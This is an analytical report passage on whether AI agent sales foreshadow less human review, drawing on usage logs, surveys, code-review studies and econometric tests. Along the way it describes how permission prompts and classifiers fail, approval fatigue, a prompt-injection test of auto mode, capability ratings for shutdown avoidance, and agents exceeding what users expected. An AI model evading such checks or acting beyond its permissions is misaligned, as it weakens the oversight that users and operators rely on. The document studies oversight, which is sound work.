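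The stall also shows that one company's sales can be a poor guide to what its models can do. By October, OpenAI's models had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, but few customers pay for proofs. Someone who watched only OpenAI's revenue that autumn would have concluded that progress was slowing.

### Did revenue give an early warning of faster progress?

A measure that is easy to forecast can still be useless as a warning. If everybody knew next year's revenue in advance, they would learn nothing when the figure was published. Revenue is more useful when it differs from what people expected, as long as they see the difference before the change they want to predict.

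The evidence so far comes from one episode. At the end of 2025, revenue was higher than *AI 2027* predicted, while SWE-bench Verified scores were much lower. Lifland and Kokotajlo had moved their forecasts later during that year. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

In April, the AI Futures Project reversed course and moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, because agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected. It also cut its estimate of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In August, his median moved to November 2027, and in November the whole group shortened its forecasts sharply.

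A forecaster who trusted revenue in February would therefore have ended up closer to the group's later view than one who trusted SWE-bench. But time horizon was also on schedule by the more favorable grade, so revenue added little new information. The later view is itself a forecast, and nobody knows yet whether it is right. The same new coding models probably raised both sales and time horizons, in which case revenue reflected a change already under way.

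Even a long record of successful forecasts would concern only capability. Scoring forecasts of revenue or benchmark results tests how well people can predict those numbers. It doesn't test whether the numbers predict how much agents do without human review. Someone who had forecast Anthropic's run rate to the dollar would still not know how many of Claude Code's changes went live without anyone reading them.

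### Forecasts that come close to unsupervised use

The AI Digest's survey included the closest question with a clear answer. OpenAI rates its models for several kinds of danger, including "model autonomy", which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown and self-improvement. The median respondent gave a 65% chance that this rating would rise from low to medium in 2025, and it did. However, the rating is based on what a model can do in tests, not on how much freedom customers give it.

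*AI 2027* also made predictions about use, expecting personal assistants to ask for confirmation before buying anything and coding agents to make substantial changes on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded both predictions as broadly correct and added that people were using agents more and more autonomously. For coding agents, they cited Claude Code's revenue run rate of $500 million and a tenfold rise in its usage within three months. Citing these figures assumes the link between sales and autonomy that a test would have to establish, so the grade can't count as evidence for that link.

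Loosely worded predictions can also get opposite grades. *AI 2027* said that AIs would function more like employees in 2025, and its authors judged the passage fairly accurate. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that checks prominent claims about AI, marked Altman's similar prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. It also marked as missed a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Counting lines could settle that claim, but a company could meet it while its engineers still read every line.

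State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. It also forecasts that a US regulator or stock exchange will blame an abnormal price move on AI agents placing similar orders at once for many small investors. Of the 69 earlier predictions that the State of AI Report has graded, 33 came true and 13 partly did, so these forecasts could easily be wrong.

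The stock market question comes closer to measuring unsupervised use, because agents are most likely to move a price together when their owners aren't checking each order. But it could resolve as "no" even if millions of people let agents trade freely, as long as those agents didn't all buy or sell at once. A card company might write its liability rule before many customers let agents shop alone, to have it in place before disputes began.

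## How much do users and companies let agents do without review?

Many programmers no longer approve each step their coding agents take, but at most software companies people still read the code before it reaches customers. The best evidence on individual users comes from AI companies' usage logs, while the evidence on companies comes from surveys and code review records.

### Anthropic's study of its users

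In a February 2026 study, Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, which other companies use to connect their software to Claude. The Claude Code data included complete sessions, so the researchers could see how long the agent worked and when the user stepped in. The API data was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. The sample covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which calls belonged to the same job.

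In Claude Code, a turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout the study. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the change came from a tiny share of turns. Turn length is only a rough guide to supervision, because a faster model shortens turns even if nobody is watching, and a user may watch a 45-minute turn from start to finish.

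Experienced Claude Code users were more likely to let Claude run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been willing to skip approvals from the start. Some of the rise may also come from users discovering the setting that turns approvals off, because Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time.

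Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. This fits the shift from approving steps to monitoring, but not every interruption is review. Users interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical context in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue on their own in 7%.

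Most sessions also contain no interruption. A typical session has about four turns, according to later Anthropic data. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, so if interruptions fall at random, about 31% of their sessions (1 − 0.91⁴) contain at least one. In the other 69%, the user may have watched closely and seen nothing wrong, or may not have been watching.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It usually stopped to have the user choose between approaches (35% of stops) or to get test results and other diagnostic information (21%). Only 11% of stops were requests for approval.

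On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones, probably because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

Claude made these judgments by reading each call in context. When Anthropic checked some by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. The researchers therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, but they can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems, which would make the true share higher.

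Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the sample, but that is still about 8,000 tool calls. If people were involved in these as often as in other calls, about 2,200 had no human involvement, although customers may well take more care over actions they can't undo. If API use grows tenfold and the share stays at 0.8%, the number of irreversible actions also grows tenfold.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API calls, and no other field exceeded a few percent. These patterns may therefore not hold in fields such as law or medicine, where work is harder to check.

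### Does capability or trust hold agents back?

Anthropic argues that there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. Its main evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If better models were the only cause, these turns should have jumped in length whenever a new model came out. The steady growth suggests that users gradually trusted the agent with more, although Anthropic also mentions more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible causes.

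Smooth growth in turn length rules out only the simplest version of the capability explanation, in which a new model lengthens turns at once. A jump in capability could still show up as a gradual rise, because users don't all switch to a new model on the first day, and those who do need time to find out what it can do. Anthropic's chart also averages over seven days, which would smooth out a sudden increase.

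Measurements from the spring of 2026 look less smooth. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* studied Claude Code logs from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The 99.9th percentile run length stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. A new model can evidently change run lengths quickly. But they returned to their earlier range, so the spike may have come from enthusiasts who switched first and tried their biggest jobs.

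Jellyfish Research puts the overall 99.9th percentile of turn length at 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure, but the two aren't comparable because Jellyfish counts time when the agent is idle. One agent in its data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish. Jellyfish also classed 83% of the longest turns as lightly supervised, compared with 9% of ordinary turns, meaning that a person was active for at most 30% of the time. Part of that difference arises because the same amount of human activity is a smaller share of a longer turn. Three minutes of typing fills 60% of a five-minute turn but about 3% of a 90-minute one.

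Anthropic's second argument for an overhang compares METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th percentile of agent working time, which it gives as about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the five hours are how long a person would take, not the agent. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, and the gap disappears for the most ambitious users.

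Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have stepped in less because they trusted Claude more, but also because it needed less help.

Differences between users are more informative, because people with access to the same models delegate different amounts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked it to verify, and who corrected whom. A novice's prompt typically led Claude to take about five actions, and an expert's about 12.

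Much of that gap reflects other differences, such as the kind of work. With these and the model family controlled for, each step up the scale added about 9% more actions, or roughly 41% from novice to expert. An agent's autonomy therefore depends partly on how well its user can explain the job, which benchmarks and sales figures don't measure.

In the same study, users made on average about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with about 8 when the user kept control of execution.

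Users who leave these decisions to Claude can still review the result, but the study shows a shift towards work where mistakes take effect sooner. The share of sessions spent operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21% over the seven months.

Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types requests. According to the later study, non-interactive use, such as an agent that a program starts every night, is a substantial share of activity. The best data on supervision therefore exclude the sessions that are probably supervised least.

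The doubling of Claude Code's user base in early 2026 could by itself explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter. If established users carried on as before and newcomers doubled the number of turns without adding any long ones, the 99.9th percentile of all turns would fall to the 99.8th percentile of established users' turns. To measure trust properly, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time while they used the same model.

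### When software approves instead of people

The best evidence for an overhang is that Anthropic could later increase autonomy by changing a default setting. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, an AI classifier checks every tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When a call is blocked, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on these plans.

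Many users had already found ways to avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 20% to 40% in the February study, which covers users at particular levels of experience and may count sessions differently, so the difference isn't evidence that autonomy had fallen.

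Users who did see prompts approved 97% of them, and Anthropic suspects that many were clicking without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual steps.

Anthropic tested how closely people check permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode missed, and neither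 would have stopped the remaining 110, about one in ten.

The testers probably did worse than engineers would on their own projects, because nothing they cared about was at risk. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were just as low at the start of the session. Data from real sessions is consistent with the test results. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

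If these results hold up, granted autonomy rose in August while autonomy risk may have fallen. Counting only human approvals would have made this look like a sudden loss of control. The change had little to do with recent sales, since estimates of Claude Code's revenue had been nearly flat in July. But Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business users in auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although teams that adopted it early may have been more productive anyway.

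Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval but worries about the 11% that get through. He is most concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison doubts that any classifier could catch an ordinary-looking instruction to install a software package that steals data. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

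How much autonomy users grant can also depend on which part of a product they open. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found no way to turn off ChatGPT's requests for approval when the agent worked on the user's own computer. In ChatGPT's remote browser, users couldn't set any permissions, and the agent opened Gmail without asking.

Software practitioners describe the same drift towards automatic approval. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some said permission requests could make them stop and think, but that familiarity and time pressure made them more likely to approve and move on. Others had seen an agent stay within its permissions but do more with them than they expected. In the accompanying survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records of what the agent did, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could access.

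### What companies tell surveys

In four surveys from 2026, organizations reported how much they let AI do alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers one by VentureBeat, a technology news site that surveys its readers. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) covers one by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

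Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring networks and applications, published another survey. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) describe its results. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the largest survey, which was run by the market research firm Vanson Bourne. The head of Avanade, a consultancy that sells help with AI projects, commented on the findings. Riverbed and Avanade both stand to gain if companies think their own oversight is poor.

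| Survey | Respondents | Result | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, August | 140 readers and panel members | 32% of organizations with agents allow some unreviewed changes to live systems | practice |
| VentureBeat, August | the same | another 24% are building towards this within a year | plan |
| Stack Overflow, published in June | 1,100 developers and technology professionals | 63% rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention | practice |
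| Riverbed, published in October | IT managers and technology leaders | 77% say their organization hesitates to let AI make operational decisions without human approval | attitude |
| Vanson Bourne, published in November | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, say it can act without routine review or human approval | managers' belief about practice |

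VentureBeat's 32% and 24% add up to the 56% in its headline. That total combines organizations that "already allow certain production changes based on automated evaluation results alone" with those engineering their systems to permit this within a year, so it overstates current practice. The total was down from 75% in July, while the share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. The drop in the total could come entirely from abandoned plans.

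The fall may not be real. VentureBeat's two samples were separate and self-selected, and only about 118 of the August respondents worked at organizations with agents. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools jumped from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the August respondents probably came from a different mix of companies. Plumb concludes that the shift was meaningful, noting that the share also fell among people with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%. But comparing only people with similar jobs wouldn't correct for a different mix of companies.

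Riverbed's 77% is compatible with Vanson Bourne's finding that more than half of managers have AI that can act alone, because the surveys asked different questions. Riverbed asked about decisions in IT operations, where a mistake can take down a company's network. Vanson Bourne asked about five kinds of AI, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which often means a script that copies data between programs. A company could let such a script run unsupervised and still refuse to let an agent restart a server.

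A company can also be hesitant to let agents act without review when its agents already do. Among companies in the Vanson Bourne survey that had rolled out AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. In Riverbed's survey, 51% said they lacked enough oversight of how their agents perform. Managers who know so little about their agents can't reliably say how much the agents do alone, so logs are better evidence than survey answers.

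Companies can plan for much more autonomy than they use now. In Riverbed's survey, 90% wanted to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but most of them wanted AI to propose work while people oversaw the key decisions. Pogorelec reports that 19% of the respondents' IT operations are automated today, whereas Kobie reports that one in five organizations runs automated operations. Neither figure shows how many of those operations involve AI agents.

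The Stack Overflow survey comes closest to tracking adoption and supervision together. The share of respondents who used agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Yet 63% rarely or never let agents finish a task without human intervention, and 60% said their organization blocks agents from making unapproved changes to systems. So agent use can nearly double while close supervision remains the norm. Salivio gives no earlier figure for supervision, so it may have been even stricter before.

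### Code review as a bottleneck

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the main version of the software. Each request records when people submitted, commented on and approved the change, so economists can study human review without relying on what managers believe.

Chen and Stratton's working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) uses such records to measure what happens after companies adopt coding agents. The data, from Jellyfish, cover about 300 million work events at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. The paper uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at companies that have adopted a tool with the change over the same period at companies that haven't yet. If pull requests rose 40% at adopters and 10% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the agents would be roughly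 30 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take.

The August version of the paper found much more code but no clear increase in finished software. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes further results on review. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes a November update with data through August.

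| Change after adopting coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | no significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

Much of the delay seems to come from code that needed more work before approval, not just from reviewers' lack of time. In the August version, the number of pull requests rose by 23%, and the share of staff who reviewed code rose by 14%. With no clear change in employment, each reviewer handled only about 8% more pull requests. But the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled.

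Woodruff, a software writer, had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to a flood of AI code by approving it without reading it. The paper changed his mind. It found that review became slower and stricter, companies moved staff time from coding to reviewing, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. He adds that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure serious failures.

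In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) reached a similar conclusion about output using different data. They found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total app use. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that a 10% fall in the cost of AI relative to human work would raise the ratio of AI to human work by only about 2.5%. The two are mainly complements, so more AI coding is of limited use without more human effort elsewhere in the process.

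*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer ordered them to double their merged pull requests. They reached the target in the tenth month. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and within months of the order, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did.

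By contrast, AI reviewed only 10.8% of pull requests across the companies Chen and Stratton studied, although about 80% of those companies used it for some reviews. The difference may come from pressure to meet the target, but evidence from one company isn't enough to establish that. AI review also doesn't necessarily replace human review, since a pull request can get both.

These studies explain how revenue can rise quickly while people keep reviewing. A company pays its agent's maker for the code the agent writes, however long review takes and even if the code is never used. But the review bottleneck also gives companies a growing reason to weaken review. In a simulation that Woodruff cites from the November paper, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. To speed up review, a manager could invest in better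 tests and smaller changes, or could let more code through unread. Woodruff points out that both would shorten approval times, so a company couldn't tell them apart on its dashboard.

### Why companies keep or drop review

Whether review is worth its cost depends on how often agents make serious mistakes, what the mistakes cost and how many of them reviewers catch. Suppose one in 200 of an agent's changes contains a fault that would cost the company $20,000, a careful reviewer catches 80% of these faults, and each review takes $50 of an engineer's time. On average, a review then saves

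0.8 × (1 / 200) × $20,000 = $80

so the company should keep reviewing. If a better model makes faults as rare as one in 500, a review saves only $32, and the company has a reason to stop. If the company is also liable for customers' losses and each fault costs it $60,000, a review saves $96 and is worthwhile again. Liability can therefore preserve review long after the agent has become fairly reliable, provided that somebody clearly bears the cost. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% said AI had confused who owns a decision.

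Customers can end up worse off even when dropping review makes financial sense. A fault reaches customers in one of every 1,000 changes when a careful reviewer checks the original model's work, and in one of every 500 when the better model's work goes unreviewed.

Approval fatigue has a different effect because most of the danger comes when the reviewer stops paying attention, without any change in settings or policy. A tired reviewer who catches only 15% of the original model's faults saves the company $15 per review and already lets through about one faulty change in 235. Ending that review would raise the rate only slightly, to one in 200.

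Agents may also lack the access they need to work alone. In Anthropic's February study, 12% of the times Claude stopped itself were to request missing credentials or access. A company that hasn't given its agent a password keeps a person involved, perhaps without intending to. This kind of review can end quickly if someone gives the agent the password for convenience.

Companies can also bring back review after removing it. An engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said that after AI-generated code caused outages, the company required a senior colleague to approve all such code. Similar failures seem to be common. Among VentureBeat's respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61% said that within the past year an agent or other AI feature had passed those tests and then failed in front of customers.

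## How could one test whether revenue growth comes before less human review?

A chart showing that agent revenue and unreviewed agent work both rose for three years would provide almost no evidence of a link, because any two quantities that grow steadily appear to move together.

Suppose agent revenue triples every year, while visits to a cooking website grow by 20% a year for unrelated reasons. After *t* years:

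log(revenue) = log(starting revenue) + t × log(3)

log(visits) = log(starting visits) + t × log(1.2)

Both logarithms rise in a straight line over time, so their correlation is exactly 1. Each 1% rise in visits comes with a rise of about 6% in revenue, since log(3) / log(1.2) ≈ 6. The correlation is still 1 when revenue is compared with visits three months later or a year earlier, because the shift changes only the constant term. The correlation therefore can't show which of the two moved first.

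Two unrelated series can appear linked even when their growth is irregular. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of unrelated 50-value random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. A standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time indicated a link in about three quarters of the pairs. When they used five unrelated series to explain a sixth, the test indicated a link 96% of the time.

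False alarms became rare when Granger and Newbold compared changes instead of values, falling to 8% for pairs. Real data can behave the same way. They cite a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962, in which the money supply and one kind of spending explained 99% of the variation in consumption but none of the variation in its changes.

### Testing for a lead

A better test is to check whether review fell faster than usual after sales growth sped up, and more slowly than usual after it slowed down. No test could help if sales and review both changed at a perfectly constant pace. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, points out that when a series can be predicted exactly from its own past, nobody can tell whether another series influences it.

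Granger's test asks whether the past of one series improves a forecast of another that already uses all the other relevant information. For agents, a forecaster would first predict human review from past review and past capability, then add past revenue and see whether the predictions get better. The equation is:

h(t) = a + Σ b(i) × h(t − i) + Σ c(i) × q(t − i) + Σ d(i) × r(t − i) + e(t)

Each sum runs over the delays *i* = 1, 2, … up to the longest one the forecaster wants to try, such as six months. The terms are:

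- *h(t)* is the change in month *t* in the share of agents' work that people review, in percentage points.
- *q* is the monthly change in capability, such as the gain in ECI points or in the logarithm of the time horizon.
- *r* is the monthly growth rate of agent revenue, in percent.
- *a* is the part of the monthly change in review that doesn't depend on the other terms.
- *b*, *c* and *d* are the weights on past review, capability and revenue at each delay.
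- *e(t)* is whatever the equation fails to predict.

If *d*(3) is −0.2, an extra 10 points of revenue growth this month lowers the forecast for review three months from now by 2 points. If all the *d* weights are zero, revenue doesn't improve a forecast based on past review and capability. When the revenue growth rate drifts, as Anthropic's did in 2026, the forecaster should replace *r* with the monthly change in that rate.

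Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), who studied whether advertising affects consumption, argue that the best evidence comes from forecasts of data not used to fit the equation. A better fit to old data isn't enough, because adding terms to an equation never makes the fit worse. A forecaster might fit equations with and without revenue to data up to June, use each to predict the level of human review from July to December, and compare the errors.

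The forecaster should also test whether past changes in review help predict revenue, since looser review can raise sales. If each helps predict the other, Granger calls the relationship "feedback."

Revenue and human review must be measured often enough to show which changed first. If customers loosen review one month after they spend more, both changes will usually fall in the same quarter, and quarterly accounts won't show their order. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) show mathematically that infrequent or noisy data can also make one measure appear to lead the other when it doesn't. They find that a little noise distorts the result only a little, but data on human review are very noisy because they come from surveys and from AI-generated estimates of whether a person was involved.

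### How a new model could pass the test

Suppose an AI company releases a better model in March. Customers buy more in April. By July they have seen the model work well, so they check less of its output. Revenue rises three months before human review falls, even though the purchases didn't cause the fall. If this happens after every release, past revenue will improve forecasts of human review.

The capability terms are supposed to prevent this, but they work only if the benchmark measures what customers care about. A new model might score about the same as the old one but delete files by mistake much less often. Customers would notice, buy more and later check less, while ECI barely moved. Revenue would then contain information about the model that ECI lacks. Granger gives an artificial example of this, in which two series are noisy readings of a hidden one, and each appears to cause a third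 series that only the hidden one affects.

Even if revenue growth comes before less human review, a government could not count on a tax on agent sales to preserve review, because customers might buy less of a new model but trust it just as much. Price cuts would help show whether heavier use or trust in a new model leads to less review. If review falls after an unexpected price cut with no new model, heavier use probably reduces review by itself.

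### An index that missed a recession

Even a leading indicator that has worked for decades can fail. In the late 1980s, the economists Stock and Watson built an index to estimate the chance that the US economy would be in recession six months later. They chose seven indicators from a list of 55 and fitted the index to data from January 1959 to September 1988 (Stock and Watson 1993, *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*). In the 251 of those months when the index put the chance of recession below 25%, it was wrong only four times.

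They began publishing the results every month in May 1989, and at first their growth forecasts were about twice as accurate as in the earlier data. The economy peaked in July 1990. Using data up to June, the model had given a 5% chance of recession for each month from August to the following February. In August, it predicted that activity would grow at an annual rate of 3.6% over the next six months, but activity shrank at a rate of 7.3%.

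The index relied heavily on interest rates. Shortly before each of the three previous recessions, ten-year government bonds had paid 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points less than one-year bonds. In July 1990 they paid about 0.4 points more. Unlike the earlier recessions, the 1990 recession didn't follow tight monetary policy.

Stock and Watson also tested simpler indexes with far fewer parameters. These missed the 1990 recession too, so overfitting wasn't the main problem. Choosing different indicators would have helped, but only hindsight shows which ones. Almost all of the 45 indicators they examined failed. The working-paper version, Stock and Watson (1992), adds that the few that gave a warning in 1990 had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. The next recession, in 2001, was also hard to predict. In *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Do During the 2001 Recession?*,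 Stock and Watson (2003) found that a few indicators pointed to slower growth, but none predicted how sharp the slowdown would be.

Agent revenue could fail for a similar reason. Suppose revenue rose before review loosened among programmers, who bought agents and then gradually learned to trust them. The next large drop in review might happen without an earlier rise in sales, because a default setting changed or an insurer stopped requiring a human signature. Stock and Watson had nearly 30 years of data covering several recessions, whereas agents have had one large surge in sales.

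### What today's data can show

The longest public series on human review covers open-source software. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked pull requests written by agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. In mid-2025, people merged over half of the accepted requests without any recorded human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written requests, about 14%.

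Agent revenue grew very quickly in the same months, so revenue and review rose together. This is evidence that rising revenue doesn't always mean less review, at least in public projects. Review could still fall after a longer delay, and companies' private code may follow a different pattern.

The result also depends on what counts as review. The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

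*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. It found that 61% had no recorded review and that agents alone had reviewed another 23%, so 84% had no recorded human review. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment. The share of merged requests with no recorded human review would be more useful, because a request that nobody merged can't do any harm.

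Measures based on comments can also mislead. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. But if a project doubles its code and reviewers write as many comments as before, comments per line halve even though nobody is reviewing less. The finding suggests that reviewers are still working but giving each line less attention.

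Data on agents' tools provide a partial substitute that doesn't depend on AI companies. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools built on a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of usage in the 16 months to February 2026. This shows that agents are acting more, but a person may still be approving every action.

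Anthropic's published data are hard to use for this test. Anthropic reports automatic approval by how many sessions a user has had, not by date, so nobody can match the figures to monthly revenue. The default also later changed from human approval to an automated check, which interrupts any series that counts approvals, regardless of what customers were buying.

Sixteen monthly readings would be too few for this test, even if they were perfectly accurate. An equation that uses the previous three monthly changes in review, capability and revenue has ten weights to estimate, including the constant. Sixteen readings give 15 changes, and the first three can serve only as past values. That leaves 12 months from which to estimate ten weights, with none set aside to test the forecast.

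A researcher who tries many combinations of delay and review measure will probably find one in which revenue growth appears to come before less human review, just by chance. Six possible delays and three measures of review give 18 comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The researcher should therefore choose the delay and the measure before looking at the results.

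Comparing companies would be more promising than waiting for more industry totals. If researchers could add each company's agent spending to the code-review records that Chen and Stratton used, they could test whether companies that increased spending the most later reviewed less than others did in the same month. A new model reaches nearly all customers at about the same time, so comparing companies within a month removes much of its effect, though part would remain because some companies adopt new models faster. The result would describe individual customers, so it wouldn't show whether total sales give the public an early warning.

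### Measuring unreviewed spending

Revenue and the share of work that people review each give only half of the picture. A more useful measure combines them:

unreviewed spending = agent spending × share spent on work that nobody reviews

Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year on agents, and 40% of it, or $4 billion, pays for work that nobody reviews. Two years later, spending has risen to $40 billion and the unreviewed share has halved to 20%, so unreviewed spending has doubled to $8 billion. If prices haven't changed, agents are doing twice as much unreviewed work. Someone tracking only revenue would overestimate that increase, while someone tracking only the share would miss it and conclude that supervision was improving.

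A large rise in revenue need not increase the amount of unreviewed work if the unreviewed share falls. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the GitHub pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the unreviewed share fell from 50% to 14%. If all of Anthropic's revenue had paid for work like this, with the same fall in the unreviewed share, spending on unreviewed work would have stayed at about $0.7 billion a quarter. This isn't an estimate of the real figure, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from other uses.

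The test needs to count work checked only by software separately, because an automated check can be safer than review by a tired person. It also needs to adjust spending for price changes, because price cuts hide part of the growth in agents' work.

The test would need data from both AI companies and their customers. AI companies know what customers spend and which permission settings they use, but only customers have records of the reviews that happen later in their own systems.

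| What to disclose | Who has it | Why the measure needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending on agents, separate from chatbots, with price changes | AI companies | gives the amount of agent work |
| Spending on work approved by a person, checked only by software, or not checked | AI companies, for their own products | shows supervision while the agent works |
| Spending on agents that run without anyone typing requests | AI companies | covers the work that people probably supervise least |
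| Share of finished work that a person checked before it took effect | customers | captures review that AI companies can't see |
| Actions that agents may take without approval, and when the rules changed | both | separates changed settings from changed habits |
| Share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers caught | both | shows whether reviewers really check |

An auditor could sample 1,000 jobs at random, so customers wouldn't have to classify every job. Each job's chance of being drawn would be proportional to its cost. If nobody had reviewed 200 of the sampled jobs, the unreviewed share of spending would be about 20%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

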